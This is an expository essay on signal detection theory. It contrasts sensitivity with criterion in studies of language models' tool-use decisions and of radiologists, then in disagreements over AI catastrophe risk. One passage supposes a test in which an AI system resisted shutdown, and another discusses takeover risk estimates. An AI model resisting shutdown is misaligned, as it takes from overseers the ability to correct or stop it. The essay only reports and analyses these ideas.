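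### Language models as observers

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model can answer thousands of questions, and experimenters can change its internal workings directly instead of using payoffs to change its answers.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how models decide whether to act. On an existing test of when to call a software tool, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases that need the tool and accuracy on cases that don't), 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. The models told the two kinds of case apart about equally well but used different criteria for calling the tool.

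Dong and colleagues built a test, FlipAct, which puts the evidence on a fixed scale. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule scores the tool from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring the room to normal, and "yes" is correct when the score is above zero. The humidifier scores +2 in the very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. Plotting how often a model answers "yes" against the score gives an S-shaped curve. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is the criterion.

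Dong and colleagues tested 44 models that anyone can download. Within a family of models, sensitivity usually rose with size, but the criterion depended less on size. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose criterion the test could estimate well, 18 were too strict. The exact values are rough, because most models responded to whether the score was positive or negative and hardly at all to its magnitude. Nine of the 21 never reached a 50% "yes" rate at any score, so the scores at which they would do so are extrapolated. A model's criterion on FlipAct had almost no correlation with its criterion on the tool-calling test (−0.01).

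To move the criterion, Dong and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it works. They derived the pattern from the difference between activity that led to "yes" and activity that led to "no". On the tool-calling test, steering made one of the Mistral models call the tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, and lowered its c from 0.39 to −0.13. But they had chosen the steering strength from settings that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so d′ stayed roughly stable partly because of that choice. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, and only four passed both controls for other explanations.

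Their stronger evidence comes from training four models to imitate the answers of their own steered versions, which made the change permanent, and then testing them on new questions.

| Model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Criterion before | Criterion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
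| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant, but that alone does not establish that sensitivity stayed the same. A test designed to establish this succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b but was inconclusive for the other two models. Other benchmarks give stronger evidence. On the five where Dong and colleagues could measure the area under the ROC curve, it changed by at most 0.02 for all four models. The criterion moved towards acting in every case they scored.

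Part of the shift came from a general tendency to answer "yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift reversed too. This tendency does not explain the whole shift, because the criterion also moved on two benchmarks that have no yes/no answer. For both of the models they compared, it moved further on those benchmarks than it did in models trained only to say "yes" more often.

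Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, steered a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Before steering, the model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others, which gives a d′ of 1.52 and a very strict c of 1.35. Zhou derived a steering pattern from the model's activity on pictures that people had labelled as fearful or threatening, excluding scenes of disaster and structural damage. With this pattern added, the model flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings. A random pattern and one derived from happy pictures had no significant effect.

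Zhou reports that c fell by 1.52 and d′ by 0.49. These figures imply that the steered model also flagged 10 of the 28 other buildings. The shift in c is clear, but the fall in d′ may not be real. Because the unsteered model had no false alarms, its d′ depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. If it had wrongly flagged one building, its d′ would have been 1.03, the same as after steering.

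Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, affects both its criterion and its sensitivity. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, predicted that temperature would act like a change in payoffs, moving the criterion c but not sensitivity. Three models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, c rose from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4. But sensitivity, measured by the area under the ROC curve, also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, more than the 0.016 Cacioli had set as the largest difference that would count as no change.

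The models had not become more knowledgeable, and the accuracy of one fell from 59% to 34%. Unlike a change in payoffs, a change in temperature makes the model write different answers, so the answers to be told apart are no longer the same. Cacioli also found that the distributions for correct and incorrect answers had very unequal widths, with ROC slopes in z-scores as low as 0.52. If this is also true of yes/no decisions by language models, a d′ calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, as in Zhou's study, can change just because the criterion has moved.

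Language models do not use base rates ideally either. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and told them how common AI texts were. Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, the models adjusted too little for the base rate, as people usually do, and afterward most adjusted too much. The training also lowered d′ by 0.34 on average.

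In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models to pick out AI-written chat messages, and each model labelled at most 16% of them as AI. Their confidence ratings suggest that they missed the rest for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked AI messages above human ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a more lenient criterion would have caught many more AI messages. For GPT-5.4-mini the area was between 0.20 and 0.34, which means that it usually rated human messages as more AI-like than the AI messages, and no change of criterion can correct that.

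## How can one tell skill from threshold when judges disagree?

Experimenters know which trials contained a signal, and they can move a person's threshold by changing the odds or the rewards. Outside the laboratory, we usually see only that two judges decide differently. For example, one doctor may diagnose pneumonia more often than a colleague, or one inspector may ground more aircraft than another. The judges may differ in skill (sensitivity), threshold or both, and the remedy depends on which it is.

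### What we need to observe

If one judge has a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm rate than another, the first judge is more skilled, whatever their thresholds. Moving a threshold raises both rates or lowers both, so it can't turn the second judge's results into the first's.

Judges are harder to compare when one has both more hits and more false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of a radiologist reading mammograms. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer is above 5% might find 80% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. With a threshold of 2%, the figures might be 95% and 50%. If these results came from two different radiologists, we could not tell whether they were equally accurate without knowing the ROC curve, the plot of hits against false alarms as the threshold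 moves. The usual formula gives d′ values of 1.68 and 1.64, which suggests that both are on the same curve. But suppose the evidence varies more for women with cancer, so that the ROC has a slope of 0.7 in z-scores. The radiologist with the 5% threshold would then find only 92% of cancers at a 50% false-alarm rate, so the other would be slightly more skilled. Asking each radiologist for a probability or a confidence rating solves the problem, because it gives several points on each curve.

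We also need to know the truth about every case, including those in which the judge said "no". In medicine, surgery or an autopsy usually shows whether the patient had the disease, but mostly for patients who seemed ill. For the others, researchers may have to wait years to see whether symptoms appear. The truth is harder to establish in lie detection, because courts make mistakes and some confessions are false. Swets and colleagues warn that studying only patients who had surgery may select the easier cases, and that a test will look too accurate if its own results help to decide what counts as the truth. There are no known outcomes for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as one caused by AI.

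Finally, the judges need to see similar cases. A doctor in a chest clinic will diagnose more pneumonia than an equally skilled doctor in a sports clinic, even if both would treat at the same probability of pneumonia.

### The judge who never sounds the alarm

When the danger is rare, a judge can have an excellent record without any skill, like the forecaster who never predicts a tornado. In a 2022 essay, "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", the blogger Scott Alexander describes a security guard who hears noises at night and always assumes they are the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with the same answer written on it would be right just as often.

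Suppose a burglar comes on one night in 1,000. A second guard listens carefully, with a d′ of 2, and gets up to check on 84% of nights with a burglar and 16% of nights without one. This guard is right on only 84% of nights and makes about 160 needless trips in 1,000 nights, but is still the better one to employ if missing a burglary is more than about 190 times as bad as a needless trip.

The first guard's hit and false-alarm rates are both zero, which puts it at the bottom left corner of the ROC graph. Every ROC curve starts there, so the record fits any level of skill. A guard with perfect hearing who never raised the alarm would have the same record as the rock. The formula for d′ gives no finite answer, and adding half a trial to each of the four counts gives a misleading one. After 1,000 nights with one burglary, the rock would have a hit rate of 25%, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and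 a d′ of 2.6, which is higher than the careful guard's.

A hit rate alone doesn't measure skill either, as with the patients who sued their doctors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says it is surprisingly common for researchers to make the mistake of testing people only on faces they have seen before. Someone with no memory can score 100% on such a test by always saying "yes". Likewise, we can't judge the skill of someone who claims to have predicted every stock market crash unless we also count the predicted crashes that never came.

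A longer record helps only slowly. There is a 37% chance that no burglar comes in 1,000 nights, in which case the rock's record is perfect. Ten burglaries take about 27 years to occur. Even then, a guard who catches 60% of burglars has a one in six chance of catching at least eight of the ten, and so of looking about as good as a guard who catches 84%.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

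Pneumonia is common enough to allow a test. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, working paper 2021; *Quarterly Journal of Economics* 2022) examined 4.7 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, which 3,199 radiologists read between 1999 and 2015.

X-rays usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so among patients who arrived at the same site at similar times, it was close to chance who read each one. To check this, Chan and colleagues used 77 facts about the patients and the X-ray orders, such as age, vital signs and earlier illnesses. These facts predicted well whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia, but they barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist tended to diagnose often. Some small imbalances remained, so the researchers repeated the analysis at the 44 of 104 sites where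 patients' ages showed no significant imbalance between radiologists, and the main result was stronger there.

Chan and colleagues couldn't count false alarms directly, because patients diagnosed with pneumonia normally got antibiotics, and afterwards it was often impossible to tell whether they had really had it. They could count misses, which they defined as patients who left without a diagnosis and got one within the next ten days. This measure is imperfect because some patients go elsewhere for their second visit and others develop pneumonia after the X-ray. They allowed for cases that developed later in their model, and the results were similar when they counted only misses that led to a hospital admission.

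If patients are assigned at random, counts of diagnoses and misses are enough to compare two radiologists. Suppose radiologists A and B each see 100 patients, and the same unknown number in each group have pneumonia. A diagnoses 9 patients and misses 1 case, while B diagnoses 12 and misses 2. B has one more miss and therefore one fewer hit. Since B also made three more diagnoses, B has four more false alarms. B is therefore less skilled, however common pneumonia is. If five patients in each group had it, A's d′ would be about 2.5 and B's about 1.6.

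Among the real radiologists, one at the 10th percentile for diagnoses would diagnose 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile 12.3%. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th. If all the radiologists had been equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases, because lowering a threshold can turn misses into hits but not hits into misses. They missed more, so the radiologists can't all have been on one ROC curve, and those who diagnosed the most must, on the whole, have been less skilled.

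This conclusion requires only near-random assignment and a reasonable measure of misses. To find out how much of the variation came from skill, Chan and colleagues had to assume that the evidence followed a bell curve and estimate how common pneumonia was, which they put at 5.1% of patients at risk. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a miss was 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio was 5.6 at the 10th percentile and 7.9 at the 90th, so their thresholds for treatment were between about 11% and 15% probability of pneumonia. The radiologists were quite similar in how they weighed the two errors, but their skill varied more. The correlation between a radiologist's evidence and the patient's true condition was 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th.

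In simulations, giving every radiologist average skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. More skilled radiologists tended to be older, to specialise more in chest X-rays and to spend longer on their reports, so effort may explain some of the differences in skill.

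The percentages are less certain than the basic finding because they depend on the model. The model also assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are. A radiologist who overestimated their skill would choose the wrong threshold, and this error would appear in the model as a difference in values.

### Why a less skilled radiologist may diagnose more

Someone who thinks a miss is 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm should treat any patient whose probability of pneumonia is above 13%. A skilled radiologist is nearly sure about most X-rays, so she gives few healthy patients a probability that high. A less skilled radiologist is unsure about many more patients, and often has to treat healthy ones to avoid missing pneumonia.

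The formula for the best criterion gives the size of the effect. The table assumes bell curves of equal width and 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia.

| d′ | Best c | Patients diagnosed | Healthy patients among them | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 75 | 31 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 95 | 61 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 11 | 9 | 48 |

When d′ falls from 3 to 2, the radiologist should diagnose 20 more patients and will still miss ten more cases. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern, which appears here between radiologists with identical values. At a d′ of 0.5, the X-ray is so uninformative that it rarely raises the probability from the initial 5% to 13%, so the radiologist should diagnose almost nobody. Most of the radiologists in the study were skilled enough that losing some skill was a reason to diagnose more.

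Chan and colleagues describe the less skilled radiologists as having lower thresholds, although c rises in the table. They measure a threshold by its position among all the X-rays a radiologist sees, so a lower threshold means diagnosing a larger share of patients. The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and it rises here because d′ falls. So a high alarm rate doesn't show that a judge has a lenient c or minds misses more than others do.

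### One rule for everyone

Medical guidelines are often meant to make doctors treat similar patients the same way. SIEPR, the Stanford economics institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, notes that this approach assumes doctors differ mainly in their preferences. Chan and colleagues simulated a rule that made every radiologist diagnose the same share of patients. Even with the best possible share, the rule did slightly more harm than good because it reduced false alarms but increased misses, which are worse.

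A better rule would let the share of patients treated depend on each radiologist's skill and standardise only the values, by telling everyone to treat patients whose probability of disease exceeds the same level. This improved results only a little because the radiologists' values were already similar. Raising the skill of the weakest radiologists helped much more. Combining the evidence of two radiologists for each X-ray closed 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. This figure assumes that their errors are independent, which is optimistic for colleagues at the same hospital.

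A uniform rule works better than training only when the people making the rule have very different values from the people following it. In the extreme case, if policymakers did not mind missed pneumonia at all, they would want radiologists to diagnose nobody, and better training would not achieve that.

Swets and colleagues describe one way of raising skill. Mammography specialists helped draw up a checklist of features, and a computer combined the ratings of those features into a probability of cancer. When general radiologists used the checklist and saw the probability, the area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87, matching the specialists. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they found 80% of cancers instead of 67%. In a hospital where 32% of such patients have cancer, the improvement could mean 42 more cancers found per 1,000 patients or 82 fewer false alarms, depending on the threshold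 chosen.

### Setting thresholds openly

Swets and colleagues argue that institutions should work out their thresholds from base rates, costs and benefits, and that few do. Their main example is the early blood tests for HIV. The tests measure a quantity on a continuous scale, and each manufacturer chose its own cut-off for a positive result. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for these choices. Two of the tests were equally accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, but one caught 95% of infections and gave a false alarm for 17% of uninfected samples, while the other caught 92% and gave a false alarm for 5%. It is hard to see how both cut-offs could be right for the same purpose.

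The manufacturers had set the cut-offs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Doctors then used the same cut-offs to test people, but there a false alarm meant further tests for someone who was not infected. The cut-offs also stayed the same across groups whose infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the costs of errors were equal, β, the likelihood ratio needed to call a result positive, should have been over 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors.

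Aircraft inspection shows what can happen when nobody controls inspectors' skill or thresholds. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks using ultrasound and 133 using eddy currents, which are electric currents that a crack disturbs. Tests like this are rare because the specimens must be destroyed to find out for certain which ones are cracked.

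Each technician gave only yes-or-no answers, which produced one point on the ROC graph. The points covered almost the whole usable area, with false-alarm rates from zero to nearly 100%. Some technicians passed almost everything and others rejected almost everything. Skill also differed, mainly between bases. Technicians at the same base were about equally accurate, but the average area under the curve ranged from about 0.95 at the best base to 0.55, barely better than guessing, at the worst.

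Skill and threshold are separate problems. Technicians at the weaker bases could learn what those at the stronger ones look for, but that would not settle how much evidence of a crack should ground an aircraft. As with bombs in baggage, the harm from a missed crack favours a lenient threshold, while the rarity of cracks favours a strict one. Swets and colleagues found no case in which inspectors had worked out a threshold by weighing these two factors. Commercial weather forecasters had been setting thresholds this way for more than 25 years.

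### Seeing differently or answering differently

A lenient criterion could mean either that a judge accepts weaker evidence or that the same evidence looks stronger to that judge. Signal detection theory does not settle which, even with known outcomes and full ROC curves. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) shows this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards.

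In one simulation, observers saw lines of 5 or 7 cm and had to call each one "long" or "short". The perceived length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observers said "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm. Adding tails to the lines left d′ the same but changed c, even though the observers' rule for answering never changed.

Suppose outward tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer. An observer who says "long" when a line looks longer than 6 cm will have a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 43%. An observer who sees the lines accurately but says "long" above 5.2 cm will have the same rates. We can't use hits and false alarms to tell these observers apart, because c measures where the criterion is relative to the two curves, and moving both curves to the right has the same effect as moving the criterion to the left.

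Witt and colleagues found several published studies that had overlooked this. In one, people watched two objects move towards each other and meet. They were more likely to report that the objects bounced off each other, rather than passing through, if they heard a sound at that moment. The sound changed c but not d′, and the experimenters concluded from this that it affected people's decisions and not what they saw.

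Experiments can get around the problem in two ways. The first, which Witt and colleagues suggest, is to compare a signal with nothing at all. An illusion that changes only how the signal appears moves the signal curve but not the noise curve, so it changes d′ but not the false-alarm rate. A change in false alarms is therefore evidence that the threshold has moved. *Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli* applied this to the colliding objects by asking people to detect a faint tone while they watched the objects bounce or pass through each other. People were more willing to report a tone when the objects bounced, but their sensitivity did not change. This supports the original conclusion only indirectly, because people were judging the tone, not the movement. The inference also requires that seeing a bounce does not make silence sound more like a tone.

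The second way is to reverse the question. Someone who sees the left-hand object as larger will answer "left" when asked which is larger and "right" when asked which is smaller, while someone who merely favours "left" when unsure will answer "left" to both. In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) gave 32 people the same visual task under two sets of instructions about how to answer. They found a bias in perception in 30 people and a bias in decision in 15, so at least 13 had both. *The length of a piece of string* adapted this method to study how long segmented lines look next to unbroken ones. Researchers can't give such instructions to animals, but *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* applies the same principle by comparing two conditions in which the animal has no reason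 to use different criteria.

So the objection holds for any single set of hits and false alarms, but an experimenter who can vary the task can often answer it. Chan and colleagues could not vary the task. If one of their radiologists diagnosed too many patients, shadows might have looked darker to that radiologist than to others, or the radiologist might have accepted fainter shadows as enough for a diagnosis. Chan and colleagues point out that the cause makes no difference to the patients, who get the same treatment either way. It does matter to anyone trying to correct the radiologist, who may need practice with known cases in the first situation or a discussion of the harm done by a missed pneumonia in the second.

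Asking judges for a probability as well as a decision would help. A radiologist who sees darker shadows than colleagues do in the same X-rays should report higher probabilities. One who is willing to treat on fainter shadows should report the same probabilities as colleagues but treat at a lower probability. The method is imperfect, because many observers in an experiment by Locke and colleagues let the rewards for an answer affect how confident they were in it.

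## How do threshold disputes over AI get mistaken for probability disputes?

People who argue about AI seldom state a probability and a decision separately, as a radiologist can. "AI risk is serious", "there is no evidence for it" and "we should pause" each combine an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is with a view of how likely it would have to be before anyone should act. Listeners have to guess the two parts, and the easiest guess is that the speaker shares their threshold, so any disagreement must be about probability.

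### Same probability, different thresholds

Suppose four people are considering whether governments should pause the development of more powerful AI. Each estimates the probability that continuing would end in catastrophe, and each has a threshold, p*, above which they would favor a pause.

| | Probability of catastrophe | p* for a pause | Supports a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 1% | Yes |
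| Owen | 10% | 20% | No |
| Hana | 3% | 1% | Yes |
| Piet | 30% | 20% | Yes |

Ruth's threshold means that she treats a missed catastrophe as 99 times as bad as a needless pause, while Owen treats it as four times as bad. When Owen opposes the pause, Ruth may conclude that he puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%, because she would oppose a pause only if she believed that. She then sends him articles about the dangers of AI, but they are unlikely to change his mind because he already agrees with her about how likely a catastrophe is.

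Hana and Piet both support the pause, so they may never notice that their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Reassuring evidence would reveal the difference. If it halved the odds of catastrophe, Piet's estimate would fall to 18% and he would stop supporting the pause, while Hana's would fall to 1.5% and she would still support it.

Owen can have a higher threshold than Ruth and care just as much about human survival. Suppose they both think that a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a pause, but they disagree about whether a pause would prevent it. Ruth is certain that it would, so her threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Owen thinks a pause has only a 5% chance of working, so his is 1/(0.05 × 100), or 20%.

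In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers reacted differently to similar beliefs. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed. Someone who knew only that Coxon left and Hubinger stayed would probably have guessed that Hubinger was less worried. They may instead disagree about what leaving would achieve. By Coxon's account, researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

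A misreading of this kind followed the publication of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in a short review that a ban was extremely unlikely to happen, might do harm if governments implemented it badly, and distracted from other measures. Rob Bensinger works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he took the review to mean that MacAskill thought things were going well and wanted governments to sit back.

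MacAskill answered that he puts the risk at 1–10% and wants to pursue many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI down at the critical stage. The review had already called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said he had thought this might be a polite way to describe a 1 in 10,000 risk. He conceded that he had been overconfident, but also thought MacAskill had played down his own worries. A percentage in the review would probably have prevented the misunderstanding.

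MacAskill had met the same confusion in a wealthy donor who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously. He once tried to persuade the donor to fund AI safety, but failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which the donor considered hopeless.

An analogy in Bensinger's reply also shows why a 10% chance does not settle what to do. If a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, you would stop your family from boarding it. If it were the only plane out of a war zone, you might let them board while searching desperately for another. The chance of a crash is the same in both cases, but the threshold for boarding depends on what happens to people who stay behind. MacAskill's worry that stopping the leading AI companies would let others catch up is a claim that stopping has dangers too.

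### Same threshold, different probabilities

Two people with identical payoffs can also disagree about a pause. Suppose both would support one if they put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more, and both read about a test in which an AI system resisted being shut down. They agree that this result is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. One of them started at 1%, because new technologies have usually turned out to be manageable. The other started at 10%, because nobody has ever built anything more intelligent than people. After learning the result, the first is at 2.9% and the second at 25%, so only the second supports a pause. The second may accuse the first of not caring enough about extinction, but they should be discussing how much the history of technology tells us about AI.

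The phrase "I am just being careful" can hide this sort of gap. If the person at 25% defends a pause this way, the other will think they differ in temperament, even though the careful person would not pause at 2.9% either. As long as the person at 25% talks only about caution, nobody asks for the reasons behind the estimate, and those reasons might be wrong. A sceptic who is "just being careful not to exaggerate" can hide a very low estimate in the same way.

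Two people can also sound equally alarmed while their probabilities are far apart. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from misaligned AI at 2.6%, but still called the situation very dire and wanted the world to do much more. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI who is far more pessimistic, praised this attitude but spent most of a long reply arguing against the 2.6%. The difference in probability matters because they recommend different responses. The blogger recommends alignment research and more action generally, while Harms wants to stop until researchers have better methods. Each response has its own threshold, so a 2.6% risk may be high enough to justify one but not the other.

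The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training fails, 60% that people shut it down after a near miss, and 20% that it could not defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five safeguards fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Harms objects that the first safeguard includes the possibility of a worldwide ban, so the estimate is low partly because people might act on the danger. The fourth safeguard also depends on people acting. Without it the estimate would be 6.5%, so the 2.6% can't be a reason to ignore a near miss.

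### Two meanings of "conservative"

In an earlier essay, Bensinger described four differences of mindset to explain why machine learning researchers did so little about a danger that many of them took seriously. The first involves two meanings of "conservative". A conservative prediction about AI is a modest one, but a conservative decision is one that turns out well even if the modest prediction is wrong. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, who used it in 2001, someone planning the income from a toll bridge should assume half as many drivers as expected, while the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A researcher who makes a modest forecast about AI and then builds according to it is using the planner's kind of conservatism where the engineer's is needed.

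The second difference, between waiting for an unmistakable warning and acting before one comes, is also about the threshold. The third, between judging AI by familiar systems and allowing for something new, is about probability. Bensinger's fourth difference is that people think about extinction so abstractly that it feels less terrible than a single death in the family, which affects how bad they consider a miss.

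Bensinger relied on two surveys that are now out of date, since both came before ChatGPT. In early 2021, 91% of researchers on long-term AI questions at organisations such as OpenAI and DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what people intended. Their concern is unsurprising, since they had chosen to work on the subject. In mid-2022, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-term outcome, such as human extinction. About one in six of those invited to the second survey responded.

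Bensinger concluded that the field was waiting for overwhelming evidence, which amounts to an unstated, very high threshold. The surveys are consistent with this, but also with a field full of people like Owen, who put the danger at 10% but see no useful response. Others reply that such survey numbers don't reflect real beliefs.

"There is no evidence for it" often works the same way. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book called its central thesis unproven because questions such as how hard alignment is remain unsettled. That is a fair comment on a claim of near-certainty, but the reviewer could still put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 40%. Someone who adds "so we should wait" has also chosen a threshold. Waiting for 95% certainty means treating a needless alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed catastrophe, and few people would defend that ratio if they saw it written down.

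### Smoke and fire alarms

People can misread their own reluctance too. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real participants, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

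Yudkowsky argues that people fear looking foolish and mistake this fear for doubt about whether there is a fire. He says a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave for the alarm because it makes leaving socially acceptable. In detection theory terms, embarrassment makes a false alarm worse, which raises the threshold for leaving. Suppose someone puts the chance of fire at 20% on seeing smoke and 5% on hearing an alarm. They normally leave if the chance is above 1%, but among calm people their threshold rises to 30%. They would stay despite the smoke, but leave for the alarm if it brought their threshold back to 1%.

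Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He argues that experts will always be able to dispute the signs, as they did with earlier inventions. Two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away.

He also suggests a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act on a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within some number of years. The person imagines that everyone else on Earth also believes the 50% and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would feel much easier in that case, the hesitation came from something other than the probability.

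Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI at AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work this way. In a later filmed version of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and participants surrounded by calm actors still stayed put. She suggests that an alarm merges two questions, how likely a fire is and how much risk is enough to leave, so people don't have to answer the second themselves and face criticism for their answer. On this account, "we should pause" combines a probability with a threshold much as an alarm does. Combining them is useful in a burning building, where everyone wants the same response, but in an argument about AI it hides whether people disagree about the probability or the threshold.

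Grace also points out that the students who stayed in the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire, not that they had feared embarrassment. They thought it was steam or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. If that is true, other people's calm had lowered their probability of a fire and left their threshold alone. That could be reasonable, since calm neighbours are some evidence that there is no fire, and in the experiment there was none. Grace does not think the students' reports prove much, because someone who wanted to avoid looking scared might well find an innocent explanation for smoke. As with the Müller-Lyer illusion, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether the probability or the threshold had changed.

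Unlike Yudkowsky, she does not think the absence of an alarm is itself a reason to act on AI now. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew gradually through evidence and argument, without any one event that settled the matter. She recommends that people correct for social pressure and decide in advance what evidence would make them act.

### A 10% chance of a pandemic

The early weeks of COVID-19 are a common comparison for AI risk, because many people who thought a disaster was unlikely did nothing to prepare for it. Scott Alexander argued in his April 2020 Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* that the pandemic was hard to predict. On 20 February, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave only a 3% chance of 200,000 cases within a month, and that many cases occurred. In his view, the worse failure was that journalists and officials waited for proof.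 If they thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people, the headline should have reported that chance.

At a 10% probability, strong measures are worthwhile for anyone who thinks an unchecked pandemic is more than nine times as bad as needless measures. At 3%, it has to be more than 32 times as bad. Cheap precautions such as buying extra food are worthwhile at much lower probabilities, so a person could reasonably have stocked up on food in February while opposing school closures.

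In early 2020, a friend emailed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to ask what precautions to take against the coronavirus. As Aaronson recalls in *On "armchair epidemiology"*, he replied that ordinary flu was for now a much greater risk, though the virus was worth watching. He later called this answer strictly correct but wished he had told the friend to cancel all travel and buy supplies. The friend was asking which precautions the risk justified, which is a question about the threshold, but Aaronson had answered with a probability.

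Alexander supports his case with a survey of an online forum about probability. Frequent users, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen after death, gave a 12% chance that the procedure would work. A comparison group with no interest in it gave 15%. The survey is good evidence that people can act differently while giving similar probabilities, because it asked about actions and probabilities separately. No similar survey compared people who gave early warnings about COVID-19 with people who dismissed it. Alexander supposes that the two groups often had the same probability, but we cannot check this from their public statements, just as nobody could tell Stefan, Marta and Idris apart by their alarms.

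We also remember the warnings that came true. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Alexander praises for urging people to prepare in February 2020, had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, citing an official projection of a million cases. There were about 30,000. Alexander does not count this as a failure, because she was saying that a disaster was possible and worth preparing for. Anyone who acts at a 10% chance should expect most of their alarms to be false.

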